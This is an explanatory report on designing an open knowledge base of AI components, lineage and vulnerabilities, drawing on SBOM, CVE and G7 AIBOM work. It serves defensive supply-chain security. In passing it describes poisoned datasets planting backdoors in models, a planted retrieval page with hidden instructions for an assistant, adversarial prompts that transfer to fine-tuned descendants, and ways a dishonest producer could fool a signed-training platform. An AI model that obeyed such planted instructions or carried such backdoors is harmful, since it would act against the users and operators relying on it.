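# Building an Open Knowledge Base of AI System Components, Structures and Vulnerabilities

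## What an open AI knowledge base is and what it borrows from software security

An open AI knowledge base is a shared public catalogue of the parts inside AI systems, how those parts depend on or derive from one another, and the known weaknesses in them. When someone finds a flaw in a model, dataset or software library, the catalogue is meant to help people work out which AI systems it affects and what the operators of those systems should do.

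Nobody has yet built a catalogue that answers the whole question, though there is demand for one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) lists rapid assessment of newly discovered vulnerabilities among the operational reasons for making AI systems transparent. Security engineers have worked on the same problem for ordinary software since 1999, and designs for an AI catalogue borrow heavily from their work.

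### What an AI system consists of

The model is only one part of an AI system. A shop's customer-service assistant is a hypothetical but ordinary example. Its central component is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model turns input into output. Training code produces the weights from training data. If a second team fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller dataset, there is a second set of training data and code. The shop also needs serving software to load the weights and handle requests, and that software relies on many general-purpose libraries.

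The shop then adds its own parts. It writes a prompt with standing instructions and sets up a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents from which the software copies relevant passages into the prompt. It may also connect tools, functions the model can call, for instance to look up an order. Some parts are never on the shop's machines. For example, the assistant might send harder questions over the internet to another company's model.

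Inventories of AI systems vary in what they cover. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the software-industry group SAFECode, includes the notebooks, development environments and hardware behind a model. Cisco's *Know Your AI Stack* describes a commercial scanner that searches an application's code for agents, prompts, models and tools. Either inventory is hard to complete because, as Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAIBOM*, different organisations often own the data, train the model and deploy the system. Ngo notes that an outsider's record of a closed model may contain little more than the vendor's name, a version number and a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents).

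The software that connects applications to models deserves as much attention as the models themselves. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets developers call many companies' language models through one interface, and organisations use it to manage their API keys, the credentials for those services. Attackers have exploited at least two vulnerabilities in it. One lets an attacker inject commands, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. The defect is in the gateway, so it would exist whichever model the gateway served.

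### How ordinary software handles the question

The list of parts is the software bill of materials, or SBOM. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it as a nested inventory in which each component can have components of its own. An SBOM is a machine-readable file, usually in SPDX or CycloneDX format. It contains no judgement about safety, so it is useful for security only when someone compares it with a list of known problems.

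That list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each disclosed vulnerability receives one identifier, so that vendors, scanners and customers all use the same label for the same bug. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the programme under contract to CISA, as Rijo explains in *CVE* (2026). More than 530 authorised organisations assign the identifiers, and the list has passed 300,000 records.

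A CVE identifier only names a vulnerability, and other schemes describe it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, using fixed criteria that cover whether an attack can be made over a network, whether it requires a login, whether a victim must do something first, and how much damage it causes.

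The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs, adds scores and weakness types to CVE records. It also adds product names in a fixed machine-readable form, so a scanner can match an installed version to a vulnerability. Security people call this enrichment, and NIST changed its policy on it in 2026. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It held 1,754 entries on 21 October 2026, well under 1 percent of the CVE list.

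The Log4j vulnerability of 2021 involves all six. Log4j is a free Java library that keeps a log of what a program does, and developers had built it into thousands of other packages. An attacker who could get a chosen piece of text into the log could make the server fetch and run the attacker's own code. Suppose that a company's SBOM lists log4j-core version 2.14.1 somewhere inside its billing system. The staff would then proceed roughly like this:

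1. They compare the SBOM with the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), which gives the affected versions, and find a match.
2. They look at the CWE entries in the record. The first is deserialization of untrusted data, meaning that the program rebuilds live objects from data a stranger supplied.
3. They check the CVSS score, which CISA added to the record some years later. It is 10.
4. They turn to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2021-44228* for the names of other products that contain Log4j, from Cisco, Siemens, Intel and others, and look for those on their network.
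5. They see that CISA put the vulnerability in KEV on 10 December 2021, the day the CVE record came out, and move the job to the front of the queue.
6. They upgrade to version 2.16.0, which removes the dangerous feature altogether.

Even here the data needs care, because the CVE record is inconsistent. Its written description lists versions through 2.15.0 as affected, while its structured, machine-readable field marks 2.15.0 as unaffected.

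The real event went much less smoothly. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US government panel, found that there was no comprehensive list of where Log4j was used. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The panel also interviewed groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find Log4j. The panel cited inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information and a lack of automation among SBOM recipients. CISA had to start a public list of affected products on 13 December, and outside researchers added to it.

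The SBOM step in the example above describes how the system should work, but in 2021 it mostly didn't work that way. Naming the vulnerability was easier than finding the products that contained the component, which took months. Apple's notice about its developer tool Xcode is dated 14 March 2022. NVD's product names also include Intel's Computer Vision Annotation Tool, which people use to label training images, so a bug in a logging library had reached AI development without involving any model.

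### From the first CVE list to the 2026 SBOM elements

David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list of vulnerabilities at a Purdue University workshop in January 1999. The list opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*, and NVD and CWE later drew on it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration did not take up the SBOM, a parts list for software, until 2018. It published the first minimum elements for an SBOM on 12 July 2021, five months before the Log4j vulnerability became public. CISA started KEV in November 2021. In August 2025, CISA published a draft revision of the SBOM elements, and it published the final version with 17 partner agencies in the US and abroad on 29 July 2026.

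The revision has 17 data fields, ten of them new, including a hash of each component, its licence and a digital signature from whoever wrote the SBOM. The change in coverage probably matters more. The 2021 elements covered only top-level dependencies, while the 2026 elements cover all components, including the dependencies of dependencies. CISA's reason is that if a vulnerable component does not appear in the SBOM, the recipient should be able to conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them. An incomplete list cannot support that conclusion, so whoever writes the SBOM should also mark each gap as either unknown to them or deliberately withheld.

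These elements apply to AI software, but CISA added nothing specific to AI and left that to separate guidance from the G7 countries. Two of the general rules fit AI badly. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, such as training datasets. The rules also define a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate, and a finished model can operate without its training data. An SBOM could therefore follow both rules without showing that a model was trained on a poisoned dataset.

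### The records an AI catalogue needs

An AI catalogue therefore needs more kinds of record than a parts list and a vulnerability list. The component record, which is the closest to existing practice, identifies one part by name, version, producer and hash. For AI, it must also describe things that ordinary software lacks. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) maps these to fields in SPDX 3.0, including data preprocessing, hyperparameters (the settings that govern training) and known bias. Fields for configuration and deployment were still proposals for version 3.1.

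A relationship record joins two components and states how they are linked, for example that a model was trained on a dataset or that an application calls a service. In the scheme Safronov and colleagues propose, training data and training code produce weights, the weights link to a configuration, and the configuration and the inference code (the software that runs the finished model) make up the deployed system. If a CVE is found in the training code, someone can follow the links to every model the code produced and every system that runs one of those models. Safronov and colleagues argue that SPDX and CycloneDX attach a CVE to a package but don't connect it to the model. They are comparing rivals with their own design, so this claim should be treated with some caution. The links also only identify systems worth checking, since a bug that let an intruder into the training machine may have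 left the weights unchanged.

The vulnerability record describes what is wrong, in which versions and under what conditions. In AI systems, the cause is often hard to trace to a line of code. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) attributes many AI vulnerabilities to training data, model architecture or learning algorithms, and proposes a separate set of minimum elements for describing them.

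An AI knowledge base needs to record evidence separately from the vulnerabilities it supports. A model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next nine, so a claim that it fails is of little use without the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection, already keeps reports separate from vulnerabilities.

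The last record describes the fix. For Log4j, this was the version number of the patched release. A model trained on poisoned data might need retraining, which only the developer can do, while operators can add a filter or switch to another model. The record therefore has to specify who can apply each remedy. Producers of ordinary software can already use security advisories to announce that a product is affected, that a fix is coming, or that the vulnerable part poses no actual risk in that product.

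### Weakness, vulnerability, flaw and incident

A weakness is a general type of defect. An example is SQL injection, in which a program pastes outside text into a database command and the text changes what the command does. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular product or component that someone can exploit. CVE-2026-42208 is an SQL injection vulnerability in the part of LiteLLM that checks API keys, with a CVSS score of 9.3, as Paganini reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026).

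An incident is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. Attackers began exploiting the LiteLLM vulnerability at the end of April 2026, days after it became public, and each break-in would count as a separate incident. A KEV entry confirms that attackers have used a vulnerability somewhere, but it doesn't identify whom they harmed, so it is not an incident record, though people sometimes treat it as one.

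Flaw is the broadest term, covering any reportable fault in an AI system, including unsafe behaviour that involves no attacker. A model that gives an honest user the wrong dose for a medicine has a flaw, but people disagree about whether such behaviour can count as a vulnerability. AVID takes the broad view despite its name. The OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database* page describes it as a knowledge base of AI failures that covers ethics and performance as well as security. Including every flaw captures cases like the wrong dose, which a catalogue of vulnerabilities alone would miss, but it will also fill the catalogue with problems that no patch can fix.

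### What "open" can mean

In its plainest sense, open means free to read, as CVE, NVD and KEV all are. A stronger sense is free to reuse, which also lets other people copy the records into their own tools and databases. For example, GCVE (2026), a separate public database, includes CISA's KEV entry for Log4j, with its weakness types and remediation deadline of 24 December 2021. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* attributes much of the programme's influence to such reuse in products and security advisories.

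A catalogue can be free to read and reuse but still restrict who can add to it. CISA decides what enters its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Anyone can report a vulnerability for the CVE list, but only an authorised organisation can publish the record. CISA's emergency list of Log4j products was more open to contributions, and CISA relied on researchers to fill it.

Open governance, where outsiders share in decisions about the rules, is the hardest to judge. CISA describes SPDX and CycloneDX as products of open, international processes. CVE is a mixed case. Its board includes people from outside MITRE and decides matters by vote. In 2013 it voted 15 to 3 to lengthen the identifiers, which had allowed only 9,999 a year. But the programme runs on a US government contract.

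The parts lists are the least open of all. CISA's 2026 elements allow suppliers to limit an SBOM to authorised parties, and many suppliers of AI systems would want to do so. A list of AI vulnerabilities could then be public while only customers could see the component records. Each customer would have to check its records against the list privately, and outsiders could not count how many systems a flaw affected.

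## What the catalogue records about each component

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have agreed on a voluntary list of what to record about the parts of an AI system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, to which they belong, published it on 12 May 2026 as *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. "SBOM for AI" is the governments' term for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a software bill of materials (SBOM) that also covers models, datasets and other AI components.

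The agencies had described the concept a year earlier, in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That paper grouped some illustrative elements into clusters and left the details for later. Experts from the agencies revised the clusters from August 2025 to February 2026, dropping some and adding others, and settled the final list by consensus. Because an AI system is also software, the new elements add to the general SBOM elements. The list will probably change as AI develops, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) by ANSSI, the French agency in the group.

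The list groups 50 elements into seven clusters: the SBOM itself (10), the whole system (9), models (13), datasets (10), infrastructure (2), security measures (4) and performance (2). A June 2026 memo from the Institute for Security and Technology gives a total of 48 without a breakdown, but the lists in the G7 document add up to 50.

### The seven clusters

Software can verify some of these elements much better than others. A program can check whether the supplier has filled in a field and whether a date or identifier has the right form. It can only confirm that an entry is true by comparing it with information outside the SBOM.

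The metadata cluster describes the SBOM itself: its author, version and timestamp, the data format and that format's version, the tool that generated it and the tool's version, and the author's digital signature. A program can easily process most of this, for example by verifying the signature or rejecting a withdrawn format version. "Generation context" records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the software was built, which matters because scans of the source code and the finished product can find different components.

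The tenth metadata element, the dependency relationship, is an odd fit because it describes how components relate to each other. It can record that one piece of software includes another or is "largely derived" from it. This wording suits AI better than CISA's narrower definition of a dependency, since a fine-tuned model derives from a base model but doesn't need a separate copy of it to run.

At the system level, the elements are the system's name, components, producer, version and timestamp, plus the supplier's descriptions of its data flow, data usage, inputs and outputs, and intended application. Data flow covers how information moves between components and to external services, including web searches and the protocols agents use to communicate. Data usage covers matters such as whether the provider uses customers' data to improve its model. A scanner could compare the component list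 with what is installed, but the descriptions may be prose or links to documentation, which a person has to read.

The models cluster is the longest. Five of its elements identify the model (name, identifier, version, timestamp and producer), and two give a hash of the model file and the algorithm used to compute it. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The remaining six are the model's description, properties, inputs and outputs, training, licence and external references. Properties include the architecture and number of parameters. For training, the supplier can link to a model card, the developer's summary of how it built and tested the model.

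A model's lineage doesn't have its own element. It goes in the model description, alongside capabilities and known limitations, where the supplier can name the earlier model it fine-tuned or distilled (distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs). A person can easily read this, but a program searching for every descendant of a flawed model would have to interpret the text unless the supplier had also entered the link as a dependency relationship.

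For datasets, the supplier gives a name, description, identifier, hash and licence, along with the content, sensitivity and statistical properties of the data. Provenance covers who created the dataset, whether the data came from web crawling or a commercial agreement, and how people cleaned and labelled it. A dependency element covers the software used on the dataset and any earlier dataset it was derived from. Datasets have no version or date element, although systems and models have both. If a supplier quietly removes some poisoned files from a dataset, only the hash, or an identifier that happens to include a date, would distinguish the two copies.

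The infrastructure cluster has one element for the software needed to run the system and another that links to a hardware bill of materials. Its boundaries are unclear because the G7 text mentions libraries or software dependencies in connection with infrastructure software, the system's components and the model description. A machine-learning library could go under any of the three, so a program that checks only one might miss it.

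The security cluster covers controls, compliance with standards, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities. A program can fetch the policy because the element is a link to security.txt, a standard file with instructions for reporting problems. Controls are much harder for a program to interpret, since they range from encryption to training a model to withstand attacks, and two suppliers could both write "input filter" for very different protections. The performance cluster covers security metrics, such as robustness benchmarks, and operational figures, such as uptime and response time. Robustness scores are comparable only if suppliers ran the same test, and a system's uptime changes after the supplier has issued the SBOM.

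### Vulnerabilities and autonomy

Only one element, "vulnerability referencing", connects the inventory directly to vulnerability data. In it, the supplier links to a database or repository with information on whether attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities in the model or system. The G7 example is a static link to the provider's own security page. The SBOM itself doesn't have to contain CVE identifiers or affected versions.

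Keeping vulnerabilities out of the inventory makes sense. A supplier writes an SBOM for a release, but researchers may find vulnerabilities in that release for years afterwards, so a copied list would soon be out of date. CISA also treats SBOMs and security advisories as separate documents, but it expects tools to join them by matching component identifiers, which a link alone doesn't allow. A program can confirm that the link works, but someone must read the page to decide whether it concerns their version. The provider may also have left out problems that outsiders found.

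The G7 model identifier could link a model to its known vulnerabilities, because the working group describes it as a key for looking up a component in other databases. For this to work, vulnerability databases would have to list models under the same identifiers. The group says that an SBOM for AI is insufficient on its own and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and advisories.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, but left it out because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. The group accepted that autonomy matters, since it affects how much damage an attacker could do by taking over a system.

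This leaves a gap. Suppose two shops run the same model with the same refund tool, but the first requires an employee to approve each refund and the second doesn't. An attacker who manipulates the second shop's assistant could take money immediately, yet the two component lists would look alike. A supplier could mention the approval step under security controls, but nothing prompts it to. *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), an independent machine-readable version of the list, gives "autonomy level" as an example of a model property. Tools built on it may therefore expect information that the working group decided not to request.

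### A shorter list

Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work from August 2021 to July 2025, and Nick Leiserson propose a smaller starting point in their memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. They chose fields that they think suppliers can provide consistently today and that help manage risk, and set apart others that may be useful later.

| | Foundational | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
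| Dataset | Name; version or date; location; integrity reference; sensitivity; licence; supplier; creator; supporting documentation | Origin; lineage; country of origin; processing history |
| Model | Name; version or release identifier; other identifiers; integrity reference; licence; supplier; origin; lineage; supporting documentation | Role in the system |

The integrity reference is usually a hash. Supplier and origin are separate because a company often gets a model from someone other than the organisation that trained it. The list contains no software because Friedman and Leiserson require every AIBOM to include a full SBOM, which covers the software that coordinates agents and connects tools.

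Friedman and Leiserson object to the fields on the right mostly for practical reasons. A dataset may have no single country of origin, because companies assemble datasets from sources in many countries. Nobody has agreed on how to describe cleaning and filtering, and a dataset's current owner may not know what earlier owners did to it. Friedman and Leiserson also leave out intended uses and security controls until people agree on a vocabulary for them.

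The line between the columns is somewhat arbitrary. Data sensitivity counts as foundational, although the memo says no universal scheme exists for it. The model's role does not, although the memo suggests that a finite list of roles is possible. Lineage is foundational for models but not for datasets. This is understandable, since a developer usually knows which model it fine-tuned, but it makes the record less useful for tracing poisoned data through several datasets. The memo's sample legislation still lists all four unready dataset fields for officials to consider.

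Friedman and Leiserson give three reasons why the G7 list isn't a true minimum. The original SBOM elements of 2021 were a baseline of what was necessary, whereas the G7 calls its elements "not mandatory". They say that some elements, such as security controls and model input-output properties, are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in the same way. They also criticise how government experts wrote the list without the broad participation that had shaped the SBOM.

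A voluntary list can still set a minimum standard, which weakens the first argument. CISA's 2026 elements also create no new requirements, but they tell buyers what to expect. The argument about definitions is much stronger. If a supplier can satisfy "security controls" with one vague sentence, a buyer cannot tell a complete record from an incomplete one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Friedman said he "liked a lot" of the G7 clusters but found many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define".

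### Known unknowns

Suppliers won't be able to complete even the shorter list. For example, the developers of many leading commercial models treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson would keep such fields and have the supplier explicitly mark the missing information as a "known unknown".

A blank field is ambiguous. If a model's lineage field is empty, the developer may have trained the model from scratch, or nobody may have checked. Someone tracing a flaw in an older model could rule the system out in the first case but would have to keep investigating in the second. Friedman and Leiserson apply the same rule to software of unknown provenance and to models that unknown people have modified.

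The 2021 SBOM elements already used the phrase, but organisations complained that it was unclear, so CISA separated unknown from withheld information in its 2026 elements. Recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential component data. The G7 document is less systematic, with instructions for marking information as unknown in only four of its 50 elements: the SBOM tool version, system version, model version and model hash.

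Even CISA's distinction is less informative when the information is held further up the supply chain. If a developer won't reveal its training data, a company that builds on the model has to write "unknown", just as it would if the data had been lost. It would be more useful to add who is likely to know, so that an investigator has somebody to ask.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX encode a model

The G7 list doesn't prescribe a file format. SPDX and CycloneDX have each added a way to describe AI components, but they organise the information differently.

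SPDX 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, added an AI profile and a Dataset profile, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. A profile is a set of fields and rules for one kind of component. The SPDX AI Working Group gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of a text. Its record has the type "AIPackage" and contains the model's name, version, purpose and download address. It also contains the energy consumed per use (0.0000036 kilowatt-hours), a training setting of 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.47.

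SPDX stores metrics as pairs of labels and values, so a program can extract "f1" and the score from the example record. But the record doesn't identify the data used to test the model, and without that the score means little.

SPDX puts many of the most important facts outside the component record, in records of the relationships between elements. The profile's specification, SPDX's *AI*, requires exactly two licence relationships for each AI package, one for the licence the producer declared and one for the licence the SBOM's author concluded applies. The working group's small example has neither, so it does not conform. A dataset gets its own record with fields for its sources, collection methods, quality and usage restrictions, and another relationship can connect it to the model.

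CycloneDX records a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and keeps more of the information inside that component. According to the documentation for SBoM, a software library that works with the format, the component should contain a model card, and no other type of component may have one. The card is a structured object, not just a document for people to read.

The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* is a text-to-speech model. Under "pedigree", the record lists an ancestor, version 0.9.0 of a model that predicts phonemes (the sounds that make up words), with links to the ancestor's own records. The model card gives the learning method, task, architecture, and input and output formats. For training data, it refers to a separate dataset component, so several models can point to the same dataset record. CycloneDX also publishes a list of extra property names for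 details without a standard field, including hyperparameters, tokenizers (programs that split text into units for a model) and languages.

CycloneDX and SPDX can both record that one model came from another, CycloneDX as an ancestor and SPDX as a relationship. A catalogue that accepts both formats would have to convert these records into one kind of link before it could search them together. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want any agreed list of fields to map cleanly to both.

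### A record for an invented assistant

Quillby Books, an imaginary shop, has built a customer-service assistant on Linnet 8B, an equally imaginary open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The shop fine-tuned Linnet on old customer conversations. The assistant sends difficult questions to a larger model that a company called Corvane hosts. A shortened record might look like this:

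| Element | Entry | What Quillby can know |
|---|---|---|
| System | Quillby Assistant 2.3 | Known |
| Main model | quillby-linnet 1.4, with a hash of the weights | Known: Quillby made the file |
| Parent model | Linnet 8B, release 2 | Known: Quillby downloaded it and kept the hash |
| Earlier ancestors | **Unknown** | Linnet's model card names none, which doesn't rule them out |
| Fine-tuning data | 12,000 customer conversations; contains personal data | Known |
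| Linnet's training data | **Unknown** | The developer mentions only "public and licensed text" |
| How the developer filtered that data | **Unknown** | Only the developer could say |
| Standing prompt | **Withheld** | Known to Quillby, which keeps it private |
| Retrieval store | 3,100 help pages, copied on 1 October 2026 | Known for that date |
| Tools | Order lookup; refund request | Known |
| Hosted model | "corvane-large", by Corvane | Name known; **exact version, hash and lineage unknown** |
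| Software | Link to a full SBOM | Known |
| Vulnerabilities | Link to the Linnet developer's security page | Link known; **completeness of the page unknown** |

If a researcher finds a backdoor in release 2 of Linnet 8B, this record is enough to show that Quillby should investigate. If the researcher finds that someone has poisoned a public dataset, Quillby can check its own fine-tuning data but can't tell whether Linnet's developer used the dataset. The correct answer is then "possibly affected", but the record does show that Quillby should ask the developer.

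Open weights let Quillby calculate a hash and run its own tests, but they don't reveal what went into the model. Neither the G7 list nor the shorter one has an element for the standing prompt, so Quillby would have to add it under a general heading such as system components, and another shop might leave it out.

### What a fixed list misses

Quillby's record describes the assistant at one moment. Its description of the retrieval store may be out of date the next day, if an employee adds a help page or an attacker plants one with hidden instructions for the model. Friedman and Leiserson suggest using a time-stamped release to identify a dataset that changes often. They also note that hashes are difficult to use for a collection of documents in a shared repository, and would accept other ways of showing that nobody has tampered with the documents. Dated copies would let an investigator check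 whether the planted page was in the store on a particular day, if the shop made copies often enough.

The tools available to an assistant can change while it is running. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data, an assistant can discover what a server offers and choose from it during a task. The G7 list can include tools, external services and the protocols between agents, so a supplier can record what the system can connect to. Only a log of the system's activity would show what it used.

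Some agents don't last long enough to appear in an inventory. Friedman and Leiserson cite work by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, on agents that a system creates for one task. Such an agent acts with delegated permissions, calls outside tools and disappears when it finishes. If one of those tools later turns out to be malicious, the component list may have no record of the agent that used it. Researchers are developing ways to monitor and govern agents while they run, but according to the memo, these are too immature to require of every AI system.

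Hosted models are a problem because they may change without the customer knowing. CISA expects a new SBOM with each new version of a piece of software, but Corvane could replace the model behind "corvane-large" overnight, and Quillby's record would then be wrong even though Quillby had changed nothing. CISA acknowledges that online services change so often that sending an SBOM each time could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. It suggests customers could instead retrieve snapshots through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. This would work well for Quillby, but only if Corvane offered such an API and included the model's version in the snapshot.

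SPDX's maintainers are working on a way to record such services. In January, SPDX (2026) announced that the first candidate for version 3.1 was ready for testing, with a new profile for these services. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the profile is meant for cloud systems where a list of software packages isn't enough. It covers which services are available, the subscription terms, how the customer has configured the deployment, how much the customer uses the service, and the results of continuous security monitoring. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI and Dataset profiles, also describes SPDX 3.1 as a "living knowledge graph", a network of linked records that people can keep adding to.

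Such a graph could represent a changing system better than a single file, if someone updates it. Bennet demonstrated a tool that gathers information about a model from its code, documentation and hosting page, and flags conflicts between them, such as two different licences. The tool can only find what those sources contain, so it would miss an unannounced change to a hosted model. Security for AI agents was on the list for the second release candidate.

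## Identifying components and proving how they are related

A catalogue can link a flaw to a model only if both records refer to the same model, and names are an unreliable way to check this. Anyone can download an open-weight model and upload it again under a new name. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that in June 2024, a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Someone searching for "Llama3-V" would have found none of the original's known problems under that name.

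Compressed versions cause a similar problem. People often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and each person can give the result a different name. One name can also refer to several models, as it would if Corvane replaced the hosted model behind "corvane-large" in the Quillby example.

### Package URLs, commits and hashes

A package URL is a standard way of recording where a piece of software comes from. Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023), which announced a free public collection of model tests and vulnerability reports, gives one for a model that classifies the sentiment of English text. Shortened, it is `pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english@da4550f`. It contains the hosting site, Hugging Face, followed by the model's name there. After the @ is a commit identifier, which refers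 to one saved state of the model's repository (the folder of files its owner publishes).

A package URL that includes the commit lets two people be sure they mean the same files. Without the commit, it points to whatever is in the repository today. But different package URLs can refer to identical weights, because a new commit may only correct a typo in the documentation, and an exact copy in somebody else's account has its own package URL.

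A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies of a file. The usual algorithm, SHA-256, turns a file into a string of 64 characters, and the same bytes always produce the same string, whatever the file's name or location. The AI Risk Database analysed each file in a model's repository separately, partly so that users could see which other models contained the same file.

However, a hash is too strict a test for tracing flaws. Changing one weight out of eight billion produces a completely different hash, but the model will almost certainly behave as before, including when a prompt triggers a hidden backdoor. Quantising a model or converting it to another file format also changes the hash. A vulnerability record therefore applies to any copy with a matching hash, but a different hash is no evidence that a copy is safe.

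Hashing smaller pieces helps a little. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage system that hashes each tensor, one of the arrays of numbers that make up a model. If a developer fine-tunes only some layers, the tensors in the other layers still match exactly. If the developer fine-tunes all of them, no tensors match exactly, and the system has to look for similar ones. But similarity doesn't establish that one model descends from another. The best matches for four tensors from one Qwen model were in four different models.

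None of this works for a hosted model, because the customer never has the file and can record only the provider's version label and the dates of use.

### The catalogue as a graph

The catalogue forms a graph in which each component with an identifier is a node and each link between components is an edge. To continue the example, suppose the developer of Linnet 8B reveals that it trained the model on a public dataset called Finch. Quillby fine-tuned Linnet to make quillby-linnet. A hobbyist compressed Linnet to 4 bits per weight, and someone else averaged the weights of two fine-tuned versions, Linnet Chat and Linnet Code, to make Linnet Medley. Another company trained a small model, Wren, to imitate Linnet's answers.

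| Edge | In the example | Can it carry a flaw onward? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on | Linnet 8B, on Finch | Yes. Poisoned examples in Finch could plant a backdoor in Linnet. |
| Fine-tuned from | quillby-linnet, from Linnet 8B | Often. The new model starts with the old one's weights, though further training may weaken the flaw. |
| Quantised from | 4-bit Linnet, from Linnet 8B | Usually, because rounding the weights tends to change behaviour only slightly. |
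| Merged from | Linnet Medley, from Linnet Chat and Linnet Code | Sometimes. It depends partly on how much each parent contributed. |
| Distilled from | Wren, from Linnet 8B | Sometimes. Wren can learn Linnet's bad answers, but malicious code in Linnet's files stays behind. |
| Calls | Quillby Assistant, to corvane-large | Yes, while the connection lasts. Bad answers reach the assistant, but no weights change. |

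The direction of an edge matters as much as its type. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so a vulnerability can pass from parent to child but not from child to parent. They cite an experiment with adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimised to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimised on a pretrained model worked better against its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models did.

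When someone finds a flaw in the child, the parent may still be worth testing. If Quillby discovers a backdoor in quillby-linnet, it could have come from Quillby's own customer conversations or from Linnet. If it came from Linnet, the 4-bit copy probably has it too.

A model made by merging others can have more than one parent in the graph. Linnet Medley has two, both descended from Linnet 8B, so a flaw in Linnet 8B could reach it by two routes. A catalogue that allowed only one parent per model would miss one of those routes.

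### Making a claim of lineage checkable

Anyone can type "fine-tuned from Linnet 8B" on a model's page. It takes four steps to turn this into a claim that a stranger can check:

1. **Hash the inputs.** Before training, the developer computes hashes of the base model, the dataset and the settings.
2. **Record the training run.** The record describes the software environment and the training, and it includes a hash of the finished weights.
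3. **Sign the record.** The signer uses a private key, which only the signer holds, to compute a digital signature from the record's contents.
4. **Verify it later.** A buyer checks the signature with the signer's public key, computes the hash of the model file it received, and compares this with the hash in the record.

If anybody has changed the record or the weights since the signing, one of the checks in the last step will fail. The second step is the weak point, because if Quillby writes its own record, it could hash one dataset and train on another, and every later check would still succeed. A signature shows that a statement came from someone who holds the key and that nobody has altered it since, but trusting that the statement was true when signed depends on who observed the training run.

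### Three systems for signed records

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records how a model was trained, so the record doesn't come from the developer. The developer uploads a base model, a dataset and settings, and the platform trains the model in an isolated container. It then hashes all the inputs and outputs and writes a signed record using in-toto, an open framework for documenting each step of a process. It also produces a signed AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Other people can use the platform to verify the AIBOM, the in-toto record, a single file or everything in storage.

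To stop developers from interfering with the record, the platform doesn't accept their code. It can currently train only TensorFlow classification and regression models on tables and images, so it can't train large language models. Vandendriessche and colleagues call it a proof of concept and accept that developers lose freedom in return for stronger guarantees.

Generating an AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training took 13 seconds or 231. The training jobs were tiny and ran on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. Hashing several terabytes of data would take far longer, but probably much less time than training on it.

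According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to files. They support this by going through types of attack and give no detection rate. For files that someone alters after training, the claim is easy to believe, since comparing hashes catches any change. A dishonest producer has better options:

- It could upload a poisoned dataset in a valid format, because the platform doesn't judge the quality or purpose of the data.
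- It could upload a base model with a false history. The platform would record the correct hash of that file but would have no evidence of how anyone made it, and it cannot yet link one AIBOM to the next.
- It could host a different model from the one it trained, because the record ends when training does.

An attacker who stole the platform's signing key could forge a whole record, and one who broke out of the training container could corrupt the process that the record describes.

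TAIBOM (Safronov et al., October 2025) covers more of a system's life cycle. It links data and code to weights and deployed systems, and gives each of these its own hash, version and signature. In principle, someone could start from a deployed assistant and check every link back to the training data, even if a different organisation owned each part.

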